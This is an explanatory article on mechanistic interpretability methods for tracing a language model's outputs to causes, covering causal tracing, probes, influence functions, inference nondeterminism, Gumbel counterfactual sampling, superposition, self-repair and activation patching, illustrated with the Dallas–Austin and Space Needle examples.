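# Deterministic tracing of semantic causes in large language models

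## What does it mean to trace an output's meaning to its causes?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Tracing its output to semantic causes means finding out which words in the prompt, which concepts inside the network and which texts in the training data made the output mean what it does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model added "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first and then its capital, and the network may do something comparable. Or its training data may have contained nearly the same sentence, so that the network only reproduces a stored ending and the concept of Texas plays no part. Both routes produce "Austin", so a reader can't tell from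 the output which one the network used.

"Deterministic tracing of semantic causality" describes an aim, but no established method has that name, and the relevant research uses other terms. The broad field is called mechanistic interpretability. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) take it to cover any study that tries to understand, explain or modify a network's behaviour through its internal components, though they note that researchers still argue over the definition. Causal tracing usually refers to experiments that replace activations (the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input) and record what happens to the output. Circuit tracing, a newer method from *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper to the Dallas study, follows individual steps of the computation through a more readable stand-in for part of the network.

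### The parts of a transformer

These networks are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and a lookup table (the embedding) turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. GPT-3 had 96 layers, each with an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the arrangement in a way that most later tracing work has adopted. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each part of each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the vector at the end is a plain sum:

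$$x_{\text{final}} = \text{embedding} + \sum \text{attention outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}$$

Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads working in parallel, and the output of one head at position *i* is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ stay fixed after training and determine what a head copies. The network computes the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which determine where the head copies from, for each input by comparing the vectors at the two positions. In the Dallas sentence, a head at the last word, "is", can copy information that an earlier layer computed at "Dallas". The MLP works within a single position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the resulting numbers (the neurons) through a nonlinear function,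 and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream.

At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the last position's vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

The program running the model then picks the most likely token, or draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. One run from tokens to logits is called a forward pass. Most tracing methods explain a single forward pass, and therefore a single output token.

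The simplest path to trace runs from a token's embedding straight down the residual stream to the unembedding, with no layer contributing. Elhage and colleagues point out that this direct path can only carry statistics about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In the Dallas sentence, the direct path at the last position starts from "is", which carries almost no information about Austin, so the rest of the information has to come through the layers.

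### Cause by intervention

In this literature, A causes B if changing A changes B while everything that does not depend on A stays the same. Philosophers call this the interventionist view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates it with a barometer, whose reading is correlated with storms because air pressure causes both, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. The entry also requires the change to be "surgical", meaning that it can affect B only through A. Giving patients a pill to test a drug can fail this requirement, since they may recover through a placebo effect even if the drug does nothing.

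Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt and getting "Sacramento" wouldn't show that the network works through the state, because a network that had memorised sentences about cities would also change its answer. A test that can distinguish the two keeps "Dallas" in the prompt and changes only the network's internal representation of Texas. If the answer depends on that representation, replacing it with California's should produce "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues got this result, though they also found signs of a shortcut operating in parallel.

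Mueller and colleagues write the size of such an effect as an indirect effect:

$$IE = m(V = v \mid x) - m(do(V = v') \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *V* is an activation, *v* is its value in an ordinary run, and *v′* is the value the experimenter puts in. The *do* marks this deliberate change. The quantity *m* is whatever the experimenter measures, for instance the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Sacramento". Setting the Texas activations to zero shows what the network does without a state, while substituting California shows what it does with a different one. Mueller and colleagues warn that different choices of *v′* will make different components appear influential.

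Causes are easier to test in a neural network than in a patient, because an experimenter can change one number and run the same prompt again. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to explain which claims such evidence can support. From the lowest rung to the highest, the questions are whether A goes along with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B for this particular input. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. A trace of one particular answer belongs on the highest rung. If an experimenter can make the edit, a second run shows whether it would have changed the answer to that prompt. The result does not extend to other prompts, and it does not establish that the edited numbers stood for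 "Texas" and nothing else.

### Present in the network, or used by it

The usual tool for finding a concept inside a network is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the network's activations. If a probe recovers "Texas" from the residual stream, the information is present, but that is only weak evidence that the network used it. In a deterministic model the complete input constrains all later activations, as *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, so much of what is in the prompt will be recoverable somewhere. A flexible enough probe could even learn to turn "Dallas" into "Texas" by itself.

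In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an older model that predicts words from the context on both sides, uses the information that probes can find in its activations. They trained probes to detect grammatical properties, removed from the activations every direction those probes could use, and checked whether BERT could still predict words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information cut it to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%. Across the six properties they studied, probe performance had no visible relation to how much the property mattered for word prediction.

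The phrase-boundary result is less clear than it looks, though. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase-boundary information did lower its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points. They also suggest that BERT may process this information at an earlier stage than they edited.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap at a finer scale. They studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to answer factual questions deceptively. They broke the activations down into features, which are directions in activation space that researchers propose correspond to concepts, and removed chosen sets of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's True/False score flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how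 many were removed. Removing equally large sets that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The 13% to 27% is partly a result of the selection method, since the shared features were chosen because the answer was sensitive to them. The 6% is more informative, because those features are among the most important to the probe yet have little effect on the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, removing the shared features still flipped more answers, but the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

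An activation can also affect an output when probes recover little from it, so an unsuccessful probe does not rule the activation out as a cause. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for image-processing transformers that count objects. Replacing certain activations in the middle layers changed the predicted count, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count well from activations that no longer affected the prediction.

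### Prompt, concepts and training data

A trace can start from the prompt, the inside of the network or the training data. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on all three relies on the same techniques: perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. It calls tracing from the prompt "feature attribution", where "feature" means a piece of the input, not a direction inside the network. The amount of computation needed for a proper causal test differs enormously among the three.

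Prompt tokens are the easiest causes to test, because one can delete them and run the model again. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats this test as the reference standard for whether an outside piece of information influenced an answer, and lists cases where it is hard to apply. A user's suggestion can be deleted cleanly, but deleting the conversation history gives the model a different task. The test took eight extra generations per answer with only two pieces of information. Detecting pieces that matter only together requires testing combinations, and *n* pieces have 2ⁿ combinations. In the Dallas sentence, for example, "Dallas" and "capital" lead to "Austin" only together.

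Rerunning the model with an edited internal concept takes no more compute than rerunning it with an edited token, but someone first has to find which numbers inside the model represent "Texas", because there is no list of concepts as there is of tokens. Networks also seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. An edit aimed at one concept may therefore disturb several others, making it hard to tell which one changed the output.

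Training data is the hardest starting point to treat causally, because the question is what a model trained on different data would have done. *Under the Influence* (2026) gives the definition that most methods aim for: remove one training example, retrain, and compare. That takes one retraining per example, which nobody can afford for a large language model. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example *z* among *n*, and a test text *z′*, the estimated change in the model's loss (its prediction error) on *z′* after removing *z* is

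$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(z') \approx \tfrac{1}{n}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$$

The two gradients measure how each text's loss changes with the model's parameters, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum where the loss is smooth and curves upward in every direction. *Under the Influence* objects that *H* often has no inverse or has negative curvature in some directions, and that training usually stops before the parameters settle.

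Researchers can test such estimates by comparing them with the results of retraining on random subsets of the data, or by checking whether a method ranks known supporting texts first. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), these two kinds of test conflict, and they differ in too many ways for anyone to tell why. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of real changes to the data. Even a perfect estimate could mislead in the Dallas case, because many pages presumably state that Austin is the capital of Texas. Removing any one of them would probably not change the answer, although together they explain it.

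### What "deterministic" promises

The word "deterministic" can mean that the computation is repeatable, so that the same prompt and weights give the same numbers every time, apart from the deliberate randomness in sampling. It can also mean that the trace is exact, with contributions that add up to the output and no approximation error, or that the trace is unique, the only correct one. A repeatable computation does not guarantee an exact trace, and an exact trace is not necessarily the only correct one.

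If *y* = *a* × *b*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the result is always 6, but there are several ways to divide that 6 between the inputs. If both inputs start at zero and *a* is raised first, *y* stays at zero until *b* is raised, so the whole 6 is attributed to *b*. In the opposite order, it is all attributed to *a*. Attributing 3 to each also adds up. All of these accounts are exact, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one. The same problem arises in attention, which multiplies the weight $A_{ij}$ by the vector $x_j$, both of which depend on the input.

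Joshi and colleagues discuss uniqueness under the term "identifiability". Evidence usually narrows the possible explanations to an equivalence class, a group that the available experiments cannot distinguish. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Whether a trace is the only correct one therefore depends partly on which experiments people can run.

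### The interpretability bottleneck

Mueller and colleagues observe that a network's computation graph, the full record of which number feeds into which, is by definition a complete causal graph of its behaviour. In that sense a full causal account of "Austin" already exists, and any machine that runs the model could print it. But it would be an immense list of sums and products, and "Texas" would appear nowhere in it. The interpretability bottleneck is the gap between computing every number inside a model and explaining what those numbers mean and do. (Elhage and colleagues use "bottleneck activations" more narrowly, for the residual stream, where many neurons have to pass information through few dimensions.) Mueller and colleagues see the field's main challenge as mapping the computation graph onto a much smaller one that explains how the model does some specific thing. Success so far is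 patchy, with Lindsey and colleagues reporting satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

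## Why is a computation that can be repeated exactly still hard to trace?

Most of the difficulty of tracing a chatbot's outputs remains even when its computation can be repeated exactly. A chatbot often answers the same question differently on two occasions because of rounding in the arithmetic and deliberate random sampling. Engineers can control both, so that the same prompt gives the same numbers and the same text every time.

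### Rounding and server load

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so an addition can introduce a small rounding error, and the error depends on the order in which the numbers are added. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic,

$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001 \qquad 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6$$

A forward pass adds up long lists of numbers in every layer. Programs that group these additions differently will get slightly different logits, but each grouping gives the same result every time.

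Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that a common explanation for why the grouping changes between runs is mostly wrong. The explanation is that a graphics processor's cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. But a typical forward pass has no step in which the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives results identical to the last bit.

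The variation comes mainly from batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together to make better use of the hardware. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums on its own. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of the additions. The number of other people using the service therefore affects the last digits of everyone's logits.

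Small numerical differences between runs can change a model's output even when the temperature is set to zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the program always takes the token with the highest score. But when two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digits of their scores can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues from a different text.

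Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with publicly available weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

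The fix is to make every operation add its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This requires changes to normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Attention is the hardest, because it sums over all the earlier text and the program often has to split that sum to run fast enough. With 1,000 earlier positions and four cores available, the usual method gives each core 250 positions. The new method always cuts pieces of 256, leaving a last piece of 232, so the cuts no longer depend on how busy the server is. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the same job took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the lab attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimised code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language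 models, adopted the method in the same month.

Exact repetition helps with tracing because it lets an experimenter be sure that a changed output comes from the edit and not from other users' traffic. It also shows that some differences between outputs have no semantic cause. The 8 answers with "New York City" came from the same prompt and weights as the other 992. A semantic trace could explain why both place names scored highly, but rounding determined which one scored higher on a given run.

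### Random sampling

Above temperature zero, the program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. The Gumbel-max trick is a way of doing this that keeps the randomness separate from the rest of the computation. For each token *k*, the program draws a noise value $g_k$ from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and then chooses

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_k \,(\log p_k + g_k)$$

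The sampler chooses each token with exactly its probability $p_k$, so the text is statistically the same as with any other correct sampler. But once the noise is fixed, the choice depends only on the probabilities.

Suppose that "blue" and "green" are the only candidates, that the noise is 0.1 for "blue" and 0.3 for "green", and that a change to the prompt swaps their probabilities:

| Probabilities (blue, green) | Score of "blue" | Score of "green" | Chosen |
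|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | −0.51 + 0.1 = −0.41 | −0.92 + 0.3 = −0.62 | blue |
| 0.4, 0.6 | −0.92 + 0.1 = −0.82 | −0.51 + 0.3 = −0.21 | green |

The noise was the same in both runs, so the change of answer is entirely due to the change in probabilities.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use this to work out what a model would have written if part of the text had been different. They store the state of the random-number generator at every step, change the prompt or one of the generated tokens, and let the model continue with the original noise. In their example, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue and then that blue is the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and samples with new noise, the next sentence may be an unrelated "Thanks for asking." With the original noise, the model writes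 that purple is the colour of lavender.

The Gumbel sampler tends to preserve the original wording because of a property called counterfactual stability. If it chose "blue" the first time, and the change multiplies the probability of "blue" by at least as much as that of "green", then it cannot choose "green" the second time, because "blue" already had the higher score and its score has gone up by at least as much.

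In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) start from a finished text with no record of the random noise used to sample it. They infer which noise values could have produced the text, draw a set that fits, and run an edited model with those values. If the model chose "blue" when "blue" had a probability of 0.6 and "green" 0.4, the noise for "blue" minus the noise for "green" must have been greater than log(0.4/0.6) (about −0.41). They applied the method to GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B to see how edits inside the network change individual sentences, and found that edits aimed at one property had side effects. For example, edits concerning gender also changed unrelated continuations.

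Inferred noise favours the original output, as the same example shows. After the swap, the model outputs "blue" only if the noise difference is above +0.41. This happens in 40% of ordinary reruns, but in 67% of reruns with the Gumbel method, which uses only noise draws that fit the original answer (0.4/0.6). *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that counterfactuals of this kind always raise the probability of the token that actually appeared.

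The 67% also depends on the choice of sampler. A different sampler could draw a number *u* between 0 and 1 and pick "blue" for the original prompt if *u* is below 0.6, but for the changed prompt if *u* is above 0.6. It would produce "blue" with the correct frequency for both prompts, but the same *u* would never give "blue" for both. No amount of ordinary output would distinguish this sampler from the Gumbel one. Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. both acknowledge this problem and choose the Gumbel sampler to get a definite answer.

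Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to the Gumbel method. Real samplers use pseudo-random generators, which may take their starting value from the computer's clock. If one takes this literally, the answer to "what would the model have written for a different prompt?" might depend on when the original run took place, which is not what anyone means by the question. People normally ignore how the sampler works and treat it as a source of true chance. According to Beckers, the Gumbel method neither follows the real sampler nor treats sampling as true chance, because it substitutes a new sampler and then treats that sampler's peculiarities as facts about the model.

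Beckers illustrates this with three possible outputs that have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 under the actual prompt and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 under the changed one. The model produced the second output, which is impossible under the changed prompt. The Gumbel method gives the other two outputs probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65 under the changed prompt, but Beckers sees nothing in the observation that justifies changing them from 0.4 and 0.6.

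Beckers's alternative is to run the model on the changed prompt and treat the output as a sample of what might have happened. He proves that this is correct if the sampler is truly random. An observed token then shows only how the draw turned out for the exact text that preceded it. Every generated token depends on the whole prompt, so none of the earlier draws apply after the prompt changes. Anyone who wants counterfactual outputs to stay close to the original can add an explicit rule that excludes some outputs and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Beckers thinks closeness is often undesirable, since a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different output may be a good explanation of the original output.

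Beckers seems right about what the question means when the prompt changes. But he leaves edits inside the network for future work, and shared noise is still a sensible control when comparing an edited model with the original, because it keeps random differences in sampling from being mistaken for effects of the edit. For a single token, one can avoid the dispute by tracing only the logits, which the model computes before any noise comes in, and treating the draw as chance.

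### Features that share directions

Anyone can replay the computation behind an answer bit for bit if the rounding is fixed and the noise is recorded. In *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses*, Dunn, Schultz and Musser (2026) distinguish determinism (whether a step repeats) from interpretability (what happened inside it).

One reason why the replayed numbers are hard to interpret is superposition. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

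$$w_1 = (1,\ 0) \qquad w_2 = (-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}) \qquad w_3 = (-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$$

Each direction has length 1, and each pair has a dot product of −0.5. To store the features, the network adds up the directions of those that are active. To read one, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. With perpendicular directions this would return the right strengths, but here it does not:

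| Active features | Stored vector | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the two absent features each give a false reading of −0.5. The network can remove these readings with a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the same function removes the false reading of feature 3, but features 1 and 2 appear at half their strength. When all three are active, they cancel and every reading is zero.

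The scheme therefore works well when features rarely occur together, as is true of most concepts in text. Few sentences are about Texas, enzymes and sarcasm at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks learned similar arrangements when features were rare enough.

Any two features interfere much less in a larger space. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. But the errors accumulate, so with 100 other features active at full strength, a typical false reading is about 0.16.

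Superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret. If the two stored numbers were neurons, the second would go up for feature 2 and down for feature 3, and no single concept would describe it. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic.

The triangle also shows how editing one feature changes the reading of another. If features 1 and 2 are active and an experimenter removes feature 1 by subtracting its direction, the reading of feature 2 rises from 0.5 to 1.

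The stored numbers may not even determine which features are active. The three directions add up to zero, so features 1 and 2 at strength 1 produce the same vector as features 1 and 2 at strength 2 together with feature 3 at strength 1. Choosing the simpler description requires assuming that the network uses few features at a time, which is reasonable but can't be derived from the stored numbers.

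### Effects that do not add up

Even if every feature were perfectly readable, we would still have to divide responsibility among them. Let *a* and *b* be two features, each present (1) or absent (0), and suppose both are present. The obvious test is to remove each one and measure how much the output *y* falls.

| Rule | Effect of removing *a* | Effect of removing *b* | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
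| *y* = *a* AND *b* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *y* = *a* OR *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose two features are both present. If the output requires both (AND), removing either one reduces it from 1 to 0, so the separate effects add up to 2 even though the output was only 1. If either feature is enough (OR), removing just one changes nothing, so an experimenter who removes one feature at a time will conclude that neither matters.

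Gradients have the same problem. AND can be written as *ab* and OR as *a* + *b* − *ab*. At *a* = *b* = 1, the slope with respect to each input is 1 for AND and 0 for OR.

In the Dallas prompt, the words "Dallas" and "capital" act together like an AND. Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut that bypasses Texas. If the shortcut and the route through Texas could each produce "Austin" alone, they would act like an OR, and removing the Texas features would understate what those features contribute. Replacing them with California features, as the researchers did, is more informative because it makes the same route push towards a different answer.

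Real models contain a good deal of OR-like redundancy, but their layers can also change their output when another layer is disabled, which a simple OR does not capture. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers one at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. A later layer often changed its output in a way that made up for part of the loss, and some late MLP layers that normally reduced the leading token's score reduced it less after the removal. This behaviour is now called self-repair. It appeared even in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation.

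McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, identified one mechanism behind self-repair in GPT-2 Small. An attention head lowers a token's logit when earlier layers already favour that token and it has appeared before in the text. Suppose an earlier head adds 3 to a token's logit and the suppressing head then subtracts 1. Removing the earlier head takes away the 3, but the suppressing head also stops subtracting 1, so the logit falls by only 2. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task to this mechanism.

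Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then looked for self-repair across several model families and on ordinary training text. They found that it was widespread but incomplete, and that it varied greatly from prompt to prompt, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Part of it comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, normalisation scales up everything that remains.

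A small effect after a removal can mean that the component did little, that something else was already producing the same effect, or that later layers compensated. Telling these apart requires removing components in combination or holding the later layers at their original values. The number of combinations soon becomes too large to test, as it does for pieces of a prompt. Holding the later layers fixed measures the component's direct contribution, but it creates a state that the network would never reach by itself.

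### No baseline for a missing word

All of these tests assume that removing something is a clear operation, but even for words in a prompt it is not. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the importance of word *i* for an output token *y* as

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(\mathbf{x}) - \ell_y(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

where $\ell_y(\mathbf{x})$ is the logit of *y* for the full prompt and $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without word *i*. The difficulty is in deciding what $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ should be.

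Deleting "Dallas" leaves "the capital of the state containing is", which is ungrammatical and shifts the last word to a new position. Replacing it with a random word could produce "the capital of the state containing umbrellas is". Replacing the word's vector with zeros gives the network an input that corresponds to no token. Each of these changes may give a different $\alpha_i$, and none clearly represents "no information about the city".

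A model trained only to predict the next token has never learned to treat any input as a missing word. Madsen and colleagues argue that its output after a word is removed therefore shows how it extrapolates to unfamiliar input, not the word's role in the original sentence. They define a faithful attribution as one that predicts, within a stated tolerance, the effects of interventions that training prepared the model for.

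Gradients don't require a baseline because they measure the effect of an infinitesimally small change to the input. But measuring what "Dallas" contributed involves a large change, and a gradient predicts the effect of a large change only if the model is close to linear between the original input and the changed one.

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which has built a model trained with masked words partly as a remedy, so they have an interest in finding the problem serious and may overstate it a little. Web training text includes typos and dropped words, so deletions are not entirely new to an ordinary model. Swapping "Dallas" for "Oakland" gives a normal sentence of the kind the model was trained on. The swap shows why the model produced "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", but not how much "Dallas" contributed compared with having no city at all.

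### What next-token training rewards

Madsen and colleagues trace most of these problems back to the training objective. A standard language model learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

This loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that comes next, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, so two models that predict equally well have the same loss, even if one represents Texas with a single internal variable and the other spreads the same information over thousands of numbers.

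The last step of the model shows how much freedom this leaves. The logits are *Wh*, where *h* is the final vector and *W* the unembedding matrix. If some rotation *R* turns *h* into *Rh*, and *W* becomes $WR^{-1}$ to match, then

$$(WR^{-1})(Rh) = Wh$$

The logits are unchanged, although every number in *h* may be different. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the same is true of the whole residual stream. If we rotate it and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the model behaves the same way. We therefore have no reason to expect training to make the 500th number in the stream stand for anything. Neurons inside an MLP are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so rotating them would change the result.

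Nothing in the training objective guarantees that a model will form the structures that after-the-fact methods look for, and where they exist they need not correspond to human categories. Madsen and colleagues go further and say that these structures "were never created", but that does not follow from the objective. A loss function can favour a structure without including an explicit term for it, and a separate representation of the state is plausibly an efficient way to answer thousands of questions about cities and capitals. The Dallas experiment found such a representation in a model that nobody had trained to be readable. Models with the same accuracy may also differ in how they arrive at their answers, so an explanation of one may be wrong for another.

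### The argument from generality

The difficulty may come from the range of subjects a general-purpose model must handle. A narrow system can have a fixed list of concepts. For example, a program that handles refunds needs the order, the customer, the refund amount and a few rules, and its designers can require every decision to pass through those variables. A language model has to deal with refunds, enzymes, sonnets and any other subject a user raises. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, considers it intractable to write a complete list of concepts for such a model by hand, and cites Cyc, a project that began building a universal symbolic system in the 1980s and has stalled in recent years. Madsen and colleagues compiled a list of more than 33,000 concepts automatically, but still report separately the part of each prediction that none of those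 concepts explains.

Yang's other point is about capacity. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more if small overlaps are acceptable. A standard probabilistic argument guarantees at least

$$N \approx e^{\varepsilon^2 d/4}$$

directions in which no pair has a dot product larger than ε in size. For *d* = 4,096, that is about 28,000 directions at ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ at ε = 0.2. Yang argues that giving every direction a single meaning would mean abandoning this packing, so that the number of concepts would grow only linearly with *d* and no longer exponentially. A fully readable model would then have to be either much larger or much less capable.

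The calculation is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Yang draws. It is an argument against reserving a separate dimension for each concept, but it doesn't rule out overlapping directions that each have one meaning. In the triangle of features, for example, each direction stands for exactly one feature, and the only problem is that the readings interfere. The exponential figure also describes how many directions fit into the space, not how many can be active together. The network has to keep the number of active directions low to read any of them.

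Researchers can also try to recover a list of concepts after training, and they have had some success. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions while using only a few at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to break down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could interpret. One would expect this result if the layer stored far more concepts than it had neurons.

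Plain neurons may also be more useful than the theory of superposition suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared explanations built from MLP neurons with explanations built from sparse autoencoder features. They found the two equally sparse, meaning that a small part of the network is enough to account for a behaviour. This suggests that generality does not force every computation to be spread thinly over the whole network. But a small set of neurons is not necessarily meaningful, and someone still has to work out what each one does.

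Madsen and colleagues cite work in which random baselines did as well as fully trained autoencoders on some standard tests, so a good score on those tests does not show that the model uses the features an autoencoder finds. Recovered features show that a general model can contain readable parts, which counts against the claim that generality makes tracing impossible, but they don't show that those parts cover most of what the model does. A list of features recovered from one model after training may also lack the concept that a new prompt depends on.

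## What do experiments that replace internal activations show?

Experimenters can use activation patching to find which activations affect an answer without having a list of the model's concepts. They run the model on two slightly different inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. This locates an influence at a particular layer and token position. It does not identify what the activation means, so some researchers have combined patching with methods for describing activations in words.

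### The three runs

Suppose we give a model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and want to find where the model retrieves the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. We save all its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, we damage the information about the subject, for instance by adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
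3. In the restored run, we repeat the corrupted run with the same noise, but at one layer and one token position we overwrite the activation with the saved clean one. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture.

The usual score is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\text{fraction restored} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

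Suppose the answer's probability is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the restored run. The score is then (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.5. A score of 0 would mean that restoring the activation had no effect, and a score of 1 would mean that it returned the probability to its clean-run value.

The scores of different activations need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.5 is not a half share of the responsibility. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the vector after layer 15 is often similar to the vector after layer 16 at the same position. Restoring either vector may give a score of 0.5, but both scores then largely measure the same information.

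### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues applied this procedure to factual recall and called it causal tracing. They built on causal mediation analysis, which Jesse Vig and colleagues had used to study gender bias in language models. In their main experiment, Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise they added to the subject's vectors had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings.

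On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single residual-stream vector brought back up to 8.7 of those points. Restoration worked best at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, which for "Space Needle" is the fragment "le". Restoring late layers at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer from that position. The new finding was the influence of the middle layers several words before the answer.

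Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of the MLPs and the attention layers separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the correct answer's probability, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They then restored a clean residual-stream vector while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) calls this variant "severed" causal tracing. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention outputs fixed instead did not produce this pattern. The early vectors therefore seem to influence the answer mainly through the MLPs in the middle layers.

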